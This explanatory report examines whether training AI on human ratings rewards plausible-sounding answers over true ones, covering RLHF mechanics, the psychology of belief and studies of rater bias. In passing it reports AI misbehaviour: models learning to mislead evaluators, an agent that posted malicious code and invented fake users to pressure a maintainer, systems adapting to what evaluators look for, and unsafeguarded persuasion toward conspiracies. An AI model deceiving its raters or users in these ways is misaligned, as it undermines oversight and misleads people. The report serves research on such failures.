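# Does training AI on human ratings reward what seems plausible rather than what is true?

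## How does training on human ratings work, and what is the worry?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, chiefly the language models behind chatbots, using human ratings of answers. Raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users, compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they think is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the first model until the second scores its answers highly. The method became popular because much of what people want from an answer, such as tact or a sensible length, is hard to write down as a rule but easy to recognise.

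It is often hard to tell whether an answer is true just by reading it. A rater who doesn't know the answer and has a few minutes to decide has to rely on cues, which are features that people take as signs of truth, such as confidence or detail. If raters prefer answers with these cues, training will strengthen the cues, and accuracy will improve only to the extent that it correlates with them.

### One question, two answers

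Suppose a user asks which planet is closest to Earth on average. A model might answer that it is probably Mercury, because Venus comes nearer at its closest approach but spends long stretches far away on the other side of the Sun. Or it might answer that it is Venus, whose orbit is next to Earth's and which passes within about 40 million kilometres of us. Mercury is correct, but the Venus answer is short and sounds confident, its distance figure is accurate, and it is what most people would have guessed.

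Before any rating takes place, the model has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and that text contains both answers. Developers then carry out supervised fine-tuning: they show the model example questions with good answers, often written by people, and train it to imitate them. Say that after this stage the model gives some version of the Mercury answer 70% of the time and some version of the Venus answer 30% of the time. (The numbers in this example are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

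Raters then see the two answers side by side and pick one. They are usually asked which is better, and may not be asked which is true. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters pick Venus.

The reward model, which is the model trained to predict these choices, has to turn them into a score for each answer. The usual way is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

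P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If raters split 60–40 in favour of Venus, its reward ends up ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than Mercury's. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, and training estimates that difference only from the raters' choices, regardless of whether Mercury really is closer.

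A reward model is a neural network, so it can generalize from past votes, scoring answers no rater has seen by their resemblance to answers raters have seen. If raters tended to prefer brisk answers that included a number, such answers will tend to score well on questions about tax law too.

The last stage is optimization. In the form that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out, the developer looks for the model that maximizes

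average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term is a penalty for drift. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalty is there to stop the model from wandering off into strange text that happens to score well. The number β sets the optimization pressure: the larger it is, the cheaper the drift and the harder the push towards high reward. (Many papers attach β to the penalty itself, which reverses its meaning.)

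Suppose training moves the model from saying Venus 30% of the time to saying it 90% of the time. The average reward rises by 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.24, and the divergence between the two distributions is about 0.79. On this measure, the change is an improvement once β is above roughly 3.3, and below that the penalty outweighs the gain. The same small lead in the ratings can therefore leave a model much as it was or make the wrong answer its usual one, depending on how strongly the developer optimizes for the ratings.

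Developers can also use a reward model without retraining anything. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. N, like β, controls how strongly the scores affect what the user sees. If every Venus answer outscores every Mercury answer, the user gets Mercury only when all N answers are Mercury. With one attempt the user sees Venus 30% of the time, with four attempts 76%, and with sixteen 99.7%. The size of Venus's lead doesn't matter, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. A third method, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely relative to the starting model.

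### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "reward". The true reward is what the developer wants, which for a factual question is whether the answer is correct. The human rating is a particular person's judgment of the answer, usually made under time pressure. The learned reward is the reward model's score. Training optimizes the learned reward because it is the only one of the three that is practical to compute millions of times.

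The human rating differs from the true reward when a rater picks Venus. Wen and colleagues list some known reasons for such mistakes: people take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve of flawed answers that are assertive, long-winded or flattering. The learned reward differs from the human rating when the reward model predicts the ratings wrongly. In one case they cite, a model was trained against a reward model built from upvotes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and it drifted into writing long answers of lower quality. Either error, or both together, can make the learned reward miss the truth.

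In the same paper's programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all of its unit tests (small automatic checks, about 34 per problem on average). The human raters had ten minutes each and tended to write two or three simple tests of their own. For training, the researchers therefore replaced the human rating with a check of whether the program passed the two simplest tests. This check predicted the raters' verdicts better than actual correctness did. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for correctness, and came close to the 0.63 correlation between one rater's verdicts and another's.

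Random errors by raters don't do this kind of damage. Suppose raters favour Mercury 90% of the time when they are paying attention, but click at random on a fifth of the comparisons. Mercury's share falls from 90% to 82%, and its lead in learned reward falls from about 2.2 to about 1.5. Mercury still scores higher, and with enough comparisons the accidental clicks on each side cancel out. But the 60 raters in 100 who picked Venus because it sounded right all erred in the same direction. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would only estimate the false lead of 0.41 more precisely, and a reward model that predicted these raters perfectly would still score the wrong planet higher.

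### The claim, weak and strong

People who say that RLHF rewards what seems plausible may be making either of two claims. The weak claim is that training sometimes rewards convincing falsehoods. This happens if raters tend to prefer the wrong answer on some questions and the reward model is good enough to learn that preference. Since raters make mistakes, it is hard to see how the weak claim could be false. The open questions are how often this happens and how much harm it does.

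The strong claim is that training rewards plausibility *instead of* truth. If two answers look equally good to a rater, the correct one gets no extra reward. This claim is far more demanding, because it would be false if raters often checked the answers or knew the subject well enough not to need to. It is also hard to test. True answers tend to be consistent with each other and with other things people know, so a process that rewarded only plausibility could still make a model more accurate on most questions. A rise in accuracy after RLHF therefore doesn't refute the strong claim, and a single convincing falsehood doesn't establish it. The most informative cases are those where a false answer seems more plausible than the true one, as with Mercury and Venus.

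Both claims are about what training on ratings changes, not about hallucination, the usual name for a model's fluent inventions. A model may well say Venus because it often read Venus in other texts, and it would have said so without any training on ratings. The useful experiments therefore compare a model before and after this training, or under weaker and stronger pressure from ratings.

Neither claim requires the model to lie. Lying would mean that something in the model represents Mercury as the right answer and that it says Venus in order to mislead. Selection produces the same answer without either condition, because it makes whatever scored well more common. Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended" by the developers. This literature still uses verbs like "seek" and "try". In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the deep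 learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio defends them as shorthand. He argues that trial-and-error training leaves a system acting as though it wanted the things that earned it reward, and that describing it that way helps people predict what it will do.

The claim that training rewards plausibility over truth is easily confused with a different problem, in which a model exploits flaws that only the reward model has. If a model learns to produce rambling text that the reward model scores highly but any person would reject, training has failed, but nobody has been misled. Wen and colleagues argue that this failure is less harmful, since people can discard the bad output. They also think it happens more easily, because training optimizes the learned reward directly, not the human ratings. The model will mislead people only if what it learned from the reward model also works on them. It may well do so,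 since the reward model learned its weaknesses from people, but this has to be tested by experiment.

### From 2019 to the Hinton Lectures

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and led alignment research at OpenAI, was early to describe the problem. In *What failure looks like*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2019, paulfchristiano (2019) contrasted goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure. The first pair on his list was "Persuading me, vs. helping me figure out what's true". Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the one that works. It is harder to use trial and error to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick signal shows when that has succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well we can pursue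 the two kinds of goals. He thought people would keep up for a while by noticing failures and correcting the measures, until the systems became too complicated for that. He also said that none of these concerns was new.

The second half of the essay is about systems that come to seek influence for its own sake and perform well in training because that is how to get it. Christiano's later work brought this concern closer to the one in the first half. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get the truth from a model that "knows" someone has tampered with the cameras but may have learned only to report what a person watching the footage would believe.

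The tone had changed by November 2026, when Christiano gave that year's Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He opened by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the two researchers called RLHF a temporary band-aid because it gives models an incentive to score well and does not teach them to help. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a remark from the last night that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

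Christiano's takeover forecast draws on both halves of the 2019 essay and is not a finding about human ratings. His main example, as Field tells it, was an AI agent that posted malicious code during a safety test and invented fake users to put pressure on the person maintaining the software. The agent deceived a person, but nobody was rating its answers, and the example doesn't show that ratings taught it to deceive. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a few days later by Patel (2026), Christiano thought better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

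### What human ratings do now

RLHF is now only part of a model's later training, and may not be the largest part. Bengio, writing in September 2026, divides the trial-and-error stage into three kinds of training. In one, models learn to reason at length on problems whose answers can be checked. In another, they learn to carry out tasks with software tools. The third, which Bengio calls alignment training, is based on human approval, with the reward coming either from raters or from AI systems that have learned to predict their verdicts. Bengio adds that raters "can be deceived, flattered, or left in the dark". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which was under revision in September 2026, still describes RLHF as a crucial tool for building the latest systems.

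The original worry mostly goes away when answers can be checked automatically, by a unit test, a proof checker or comparison with a known answer. The reward is then called verifiable, and an answer gains nothing by sounding confident. According to Shapira and colleagues, a verifiable reward favours bad answers only if someone has specified the check badly, whereas a reward learned from preferences can favour them even when it works as designed. The planet question has a known answer, so it could be checked automatically, but a question about whether to accept a settlement offer or what caused a war could not.

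For questions of that kind, human judgement is increasingly used at an earlier stage, to help produce the criteria for scoring outputs. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (May 2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, starts from pairs of outputs that people have already compared and has an AI model write five candidate rubrics, or lists of criteria, for each pair. A verifier checks whether each rubric supports the human's choice, and an AI judge then applies the resulting collection to new outputs to produce the reward. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write the rubrics for long research reports. Only one part of that model's own reward rests directly on human comparisons, the part for ranking the report people preferred above the one they rejected. The rest comes from an AI judge and from getting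 the format right.

Written criteria have the advantage that a developer can read them and remove a bad one. But both papers test a rubric by whether it agrees with the raters. "Gives a direct answer and supports it with a specific figure" is a reasonable criterion, but it also picks Venus, as 60 raters in 100 did. It would therefore pass the test, and an AI judge could then apply it to any number of answers that no person reads.

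## How do people decide whether to believe what they are told?

The raters who picked Venus had a few minutes to choose between two answers, with only what they remembered about the solar system to go on. Most people are usually in a similar position. Nearly everything anyone knows about history, medicine or yesterday's news came from somebody else, and nobody has time to check more than a little of it.

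In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) gave that name to the mental processes people use to decide how far to trust what others tell them. Their argument that people have such processes is partly evolutionary. A listener wants true information, while a speaker wants to influence the listener, and a falsehood may do that just as well. If listeners believed everything, deception could cancel out whatever they gained from listening. Yet people constantly rely on what others tell them, which suggests that they sort good information from bad well enough to benefit on average.

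### Judging the speaker and judging the claim

People decide partly by judging the speaker. A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning she knows the subject, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share what she knows. Both depend on the circumstances. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is usually a good guide to Japanese prints, but she is less reliable when she wants to sell the print being discussed. Judging each case takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very quickly. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which trustworthiness ratings of strangers' faces seen for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made with no time limit.

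People also judge the claim itself by comparing it with what they already believe. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil. This check takes almost no effort, because understanding Lucy's sentence has already brought your beliefs about Gil to mind. But it uses only the few beliefs that the sentence calls up, so you can miss a conflict with something else you know.

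When people check whether a claim is plausible, they rely on cues and on how well it fits their prior beliefs, without consulting outside evidence. This is usually worth doing because most people aren't lying most of the time, those who speak easily about a subject often know it, and many false claims conflict with something the listener knows. But people easily accept that Venus is the closest planet to Earth because they remember that its orbit is next to ours, even though Mercury is closer on average.

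Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, gives an example in which people can't judge an answer by whether it fits what they already know. A student asks an AI model why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. One answer is that some of the ball's energy turns into heat and sound as it squashes against the floor, which is right and fits what the student knows. Another is that each bounce simply uses up energy, which clashes with the school rule that energy is conserved. A third is that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity drains a little energy on every ascent. This is wrong, because gravity returns all of that energy on the way down. But the terminology goes beyond the everyday ideas that the question brings to mind, so the answer neither fits nor clashes with them. A careful student would take this as a reason to look further, while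 a less careful one would accept the answer because its wording is impressive.

### What makes a claim sound true

One cue is fluency, or how easily people take in a statement. Repetition increases it. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate sixty plausible statements, on subjects they were unlikely to know about, from 1 (false) to 7 (true). The students did this in three sessions, two weeks apart, and twenty of the statements appeared in every session. The average rating of these repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings of the new statements stayed flat. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The shift was only half a point, but the students had received no evidence between sessions.

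Detail can make a claim seem more likely, even though each added detail is one more thing that could be wrong. In a 1983 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable. Some of them may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", which would make their answer less of a mistake. Still, readers often take extra detail in an answer as a reason to believe it.

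Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses in a mock trial. As Kubsch summarizes the result, people prefer the confident source until an error shows that its confidence was unwarranted, then switch to the source whose confidence tracks its accuracy. Someone who never learns of the error therefore keeps preferring the confident source.

Prior belief can have a very large effect on whether people accept an argument. In 1983 Evans, Barston and Pollard gave people short arguments and asked them to judge only whether the conclusion followed. For example, if no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, though this sounds false. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though this is obviously true. Participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and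 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They also accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. They therefore accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones, even though they had everything they needed to check both.

### Are people easy to fool?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert thought these failures start as soon as people understand a statement. In one of his experiments, participants read statements about words in Hopi, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Sometimes the experimenters distracted them during the signal. Later, the distracted participants tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people can't understand a sentence without at first believing it, and that rejecting it is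 a separate step that takes effort and can be prevented by distraction.

Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care whether a Monishna is a star, because they could infer nothing from the statement being false. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the procedure with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Kubsch cites similar evidence from studies by Richter, Isberner and others, in which readers slowed down when a claim contradicted what they knew, even when their task required them to ignore the contradiction. This research on automatic validation suggests that readers start checking a claim while they are comprehending it, but it doesn't show that they act on the result.

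Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the 2010 paper, goes further in Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, arguing that people are too hard to influence rather than too easy. Of about 4,400 American soldiers captured in the Korean War, 23 went over to the Chinese side after what the press called brainwashing, and Mercier doubts that any of them were real converts. On this view, people who are tired or distracted become more stubborn, because they fall back on the beliefs they already have. Falsehoods spread mainly when they already appeal to people's intuitions, and people who hold a popular misconception have usually heard the correct version and rejected it.

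By contrast, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory that people assume others are honest unless something, such as an obvious motive to lie, makes them suspicious. On his account, they are right to do so because most of what people say is honest. Sperber and colleagues object to any theory of this type, arguing that people who weren't already on the lookout couldn't notice the things that are supposed to make them suspicious. They compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide because everyone is half watching where the others are going.

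Shieber (2023), in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, argues that epistemic vigilance can't be real, because fifty years of social psychology have found people bad at detecting deception, honesty and competence. Shieber suggests that listeners pay more attention to a speaker's social status than to whether the speaker is telling the truth. The evidence that people are bad at detecting lies is strong. Bond and DePaulo's standard 2006 review found that people correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, little better than chance. Sperber and colleagues cite the same review and accept that it is hard to spot lies from a person's manner, but their theory relies more on track records, motives and whether a claim fits what the listener already knows. Shieber's objection is therefore strongest against judgements based on manner alone, and readers who can't assess an answer's content have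 little besides manner to judge by.

A newer result also challenges Mercier's optimism. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had its safeguards removed in some versions of the experiment. Without safeguards, the model raised belief when told to argue for the theory as effectively as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Participants also rated the model more positively when it argued for the conspiracy. Mercier would expect people to be most open to persuasion when they are undecided, as these participants were, but raters are often undecided too.

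### Sensitivity and criterion

People can be hard to convince and still bad at telling true from false. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes true claims from false ones. The criterion is how true a claim has to seem before that person accepts it.

Imagine three readers who each see 100 true answers and 100 false ones:

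| Reader | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 84 | 50 | 1 |
| Ben | 50 | 16 | 1 |
| Carla | 84 | 16 | 2 |

Sensitivity, written d′, is z(share of true answers accepted) − z(share of false answers accepted), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For Ann this is about 1 − 0, and for Ben about 0 − (−1), so both have a d′ of about 1. Ben looks more sceptical because his false positive rate, the share of false answers he accepts, is a third of Ann's. But he also rejects half of the true answers, and he is no better than Ann at telling true from false. Carla is better at this than both of them.

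Mercier's claim that people are stubborn is mostly about the criterion, or how readily they believe a statement, whereas the lie-detection figures measure sensitivity, or how well they tell lies from truths. Sensitivity is low, with a d′ of only about 0.2, so Levine's default of believing people is sensible. If nine statements in ten are honest, believing everything makes you right 90% of the time, while judging as Bond and DePaulo's participants did would make you right about 60% of the time.

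Participants in the study by Evans and colleagues used a looser criterion for accepting believable conclusions than unbelievable ones. On the usual assumptions, they were also worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, with a sensitivity of about 0.7 compared with 1.4 for unbelievable conclusions. Later researchers have disputed whether belief changes anything except the criterion.

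RLHF usually asks raters for a comparison, and this changes what their scepticism can do. A rater with two answers on the screen doesn't have to believe either of them, but does have to pick one. A general reluctance to believe lowers both answers equally and cancels out. What remains is sensitivity, along with any advantage that cues give to one side:

P(rater picks the true answer) = Φ((d′ − b) / √2)

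Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value, and b is how much truer the false answer seems because of its cues, in the same units as d′. Raters with a d′ of 1 and no misleading cues would pick the true answer 76% of the time. For 60 out of 100 such raters to pick Venus, as in the earlier example, b has to be about 1.4, which means the cues affect their choices more than the truth does. Training would still reward Venus even if the raters were as stubborn as Mercier says and believed neither answer.

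### When nobody pays for being wrong

Kubsch accepts that Mercier is right about conversations between people, but thinks the reason he is right doesn't carry over to AI. People who speak fluently and confidently lose reputation over time if their confidence turns out to be misplaced, so sounding sure gives listeners some evidence about whether to believe them. A model trained towards what readers prefer can sound just as fluent and confident without that accountability. Kubsch argues that readers' vigilance still works as it always did, but that optimization has stopped the cues it relies on from indicating what they used to.

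Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls features such as a language model's fluency "honest non-signals". The fluency is real, but while a person has to know a subject to talk fluently about it at length, a model can do so whether or not it has the facts right. People have learned to discount an advertiser's boasts, partly because the advertiser obviously wants something, but a chatbot's answer doesn't look like a sales pitch and seems to have taken work.

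The part of this argument about people is well supported. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review several experiments in which confident speakers persuaded at first but lost credibility once they were proven wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged held up better. Models vary more than Kubsch suggests. When Ulmer and colleagues compared the wording of five commercial models with whether their answers were correct, the models' use of phrases like "certainly" and "possibly" ranged from matching correctness perfectly to running opposite to it. They also cite a March 2025 test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Confident wording from an AI model can therefore be informative, but readers can't easily tell for which models and topics.

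It is even less clear that training on approval is what removed the anchor. Maynard attributes fluency to how language models work in general, and a model trained only to imitate text would also write fluently and have no reputation to lose. Kubsch cites studies in which people preferred an agreeable model and trusted it more. These show that training on ratings could reward agreeableness, but not how much it has done so. If all of a model's answers are equally fluent, fluency can still mislead a user who reads only one, but it gives neither answer an advantage when a rater compares two. A cue can distort the ratings only if it is stronger in the wrong answer than in the right one, as confidence and familiarity are in the Venus example.

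Mercier hasn't answered Kubsch in print, but his likely reply is fairly clear from an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, in which he also says he doesn't know much about language models. He argues that what ultimately matters is who vouches for a piece of information and whose reputation suffers if it is false. He compares AI text to doctored photographs, which have existed for decades without stopping people from trusting a picture in a newspaper they consider reliable. A company that sells a chatbot also has a reputation, and if the chatbot's answers keep letting people down, they will notice and stop relying on it. Maynard allows for this possibility too, since much of people's vigilance is learned, and they may come to discount a chatbot's polish as they did with advertising.

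This reply is reasonable for the public's trust in AI over the years, but it works less well for ratings. A speaker's reputation suffers only if listeners find out about the errors, and someone who accepts the Venus answer may never learn that it is wrong. Raters are in a worse position because they vote first. If an error came to light later, the reward model would already have learned from their preference, and their annoyance wouldn't change it. Mock jurors turned against an overconfident witness after learning of a mistake, but a comparison screen doesn't normally tell raters about mistakes.

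### What users do in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how often people question AI answers outside the laboratory. They collected 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, from conversations that users shared publicly or agreed to release for research. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to something checkable. An AI classifier sorted these replies into checking ("What is your source?"), challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction) and accepting (carrying on without doing either). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies.

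People often had little to inspect. Around 32% of the answers mentioned research, reports or experts, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The detector for these mentions was imperfect, and allowing for its errors lowers the ratio from about 24 to 1 to somewhere between 10 and 20 to 1. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were exported. Even so, such mentions and links were almost uncorrelated, so an answer that mentioned experts was hardly more likely than any other to provide a link.

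Users checked and challenged answers slightly more when the answers appealed to authority or included links. Hedging made little difference. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. These results don't fit well with the idea that such cues and confident wording simply make people less vigilant. However, the study observed conversations and didn't vary the wording. Models may appeal to authority most on contested questions, where users would have pushed back anyway.

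The type of conversation predicted scrutiny better than the wording did, though neither predicted it well. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. This group included 14% of those about technical help and 5% of those about writing. That fits Mercier's point about feedback, since someone who tries a wrong fix for a broken program tends to see it fail.

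The 28.7% figure is better evidence of the users' criterion (how readily they accepted an answer) than of their sensitivity (how well they told right answers from wrong ones). Biswas and Lin didn't record which answers were correct, so the users may have questioned the right ones and accepted the wrong ones, or the reverse. Some who seemed to accept an answer may also have looked it up elsewhere. Those who typed "Are you sure?" were asking the same model that had made the claim.

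## What mistakes do raters make when they grade AI answers?

To find raters' mistakes, researchers need to compare their ratings with a second, better judgement of the same answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected both for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. The models they tested are several generations old, but human raters have probably changed much less.

Four models and some human writers responded to requests to summarize a news article, describe a product for Amazon or explain how to do something. One group of crowdworkers checked each answer for ten types of error: whether it was harmful, contained language mistakes, claimed abilities a chatbot lacks, repeated itself, refused a reasonable request, ignored formatting instructions, went off topic, got facts wrong, misrepresented material in the request or contradicted itself. A separate group scored the same answers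 from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The study included 900 answers and 4,440 annotations, counting quality checks.

The researchers then used a Lasso regression, which drops weak predictors, to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten types lowered it. Refusals had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresentations had far smaller ones. The other four types appeared in under 1% of answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

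The penalty on factual errors may be small because the people scoring quality noticed the errors and didn't mind, or because they never noticed them. The penalty may also be larger than it appears, because unreliable labels make any effect look smaller, and crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Whatever the reason, a reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize false answers less than refusals.

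Raters also let one judgement affect another. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these answers down as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people quickly decide an answer is bad and then expect to find other things wrong with it.

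### Confident answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied how the answers sounded. They gave the models hidden instructions to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words or to use complex language, and compared the results with answers written without such an instruction. This produced 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations, with separate groups scoring quality, looking for errors, and rating assertiveness and complexity. Since the instructions might also change how often the models were wrong, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. With refusals left out, the two sets of judges reported factual errors at these rates:

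| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

When answers were cautious, crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did, but when answers were assertive, they reported less than a tenth as many. The instructions about complexity made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

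The researchers' own labels are imperfect, because they knew what they were testing and could often have guessed from an answer's tone which instruction the model had been given. Their percentages correspond to about 14 wrong answers out of 57 in the assertive group and 6 out of 48 in the cautious group, and with samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. So the experiment doesn't establish that telling a model to sound sure makes it wrong more often. But the crowdworkers' ratings imply that assertive answers had less than a third as many errors as cautious ones, and the researchers' labels would have to be badly wrong for those ratings to be right.

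Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68). Raters may reward an assertive tone, but good answers may just sound more assertive, because a model can state a recipe plainly when it has the right one. Raters may also describe an answer as more assertive because they like it. The hidden instructions are better evidence, because the researchers assigned them. Cautious answers received the lowest scores, and assertive ones scored slightly above the baseline. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make answers shorter, so raters may have marked these answers down for giving less information.

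### Length, lists and citations

Raters also tend to prefer longer answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people compared up to four answers to the same prompt and scored each from 1 to 100. Across 29,347 answers, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and for other features of the text. That is about a tenth of the typical gap between the best and worst answers to a prompt. Scores were also 1.9 points higher for each standard deviation increase in lists and headings, and 2.1 points lower for each standard deviation increase in refusals or disclaimers.

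Participants also judged the answers they chose as more factual and informative when those answers were longer. These judgments were almost unrelated to how many numbers and names an answer contained for its length. Participants may therefore have used length as a sign of informativeness. This could have been reasonable, since the median answer had only 57 words and a longer one may well have told them more. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, which suggests that the judgments partly reflected personal preferences about length.

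Other studies also find that raters prefer longer answers, but often only slightly. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers people chose were only slightly longer than those they rejected. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and AI judges in several languages, found a slight human preference for the longer answer. That preference grew with the difference in length but shrank once the difference passed 100 words. Hosking and colleagues also found that raters liked longer answers until repetition became a problem. In the planet example, a preference for length would favor the correct answer, which is longer, but a preference for confidence would count against it because it includes the word "probably".

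Citations give clearer evidence of a mistake, because a reader can check whether a source supports the claim attached to it. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes by users comparing AI models that search the web. Each additional supporting citation helped an answer win votes (coefficient 0.29), but an irrelevant one helped almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users seem to have rewarded citations without checking many of them.

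### What preference datasets reward

Studies like these look for cues that researchers already suspect. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) audited seven preference datasets without choosing the cues in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe how two answers differ using a few of 32 recurring features. An AI model then put each feature into words, and the researchers measured how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred over another answer of the same length.

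On LMArena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. Refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, even though the refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters instead favoured answers that refused violent or illegal requests.

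Raters' response to confidence also varies between datasets. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points, and on the discussion site Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers gained 8. But in PRISM, where many conversations were about subjects such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definite opinions lost 8 points. In a fourth dataset, Community Alignment, making the answer depend on the user's circumstances had no significant effect. Raters seem to like a confident tone when they want practical help and dislike it when they want a balanced account of a controversy.

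These effects are correlations, and raters may be reacting to something else that tends to appear in answers with the same feature. For example, Community Alignment's raters strongly disfavoured answers that emphasized sustainability, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to the user's question. The audit also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. It can therefore show that raters favour certain formatting, but not how often they choose a well-formatted wrong answer over a correct one.

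### Does expertise help?

Scientists appear to treat citations differently from ordinary users. On *SciArena*, a platform built by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), researchers vote between two models' answers to questions about scientific literature. Both models draw on the same retrieved papers, and the platform removes formatting such as bold text and bullet points so that it can't sway the vote. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8. Length made no significant difference. In a second dataset of only 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, answers lost votes when their citations didn't match the reference list.

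Expertise may explain the contrast with Search Arena, but so may the removal of formatting or Hou and colleagues' adjustment for how much content was unique to each answer. Citations also seem to sway people who vote on academic writing. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of citations almost determined the votes on literature reviews, and that selective answers with better analysis often lost to ones that cited more.

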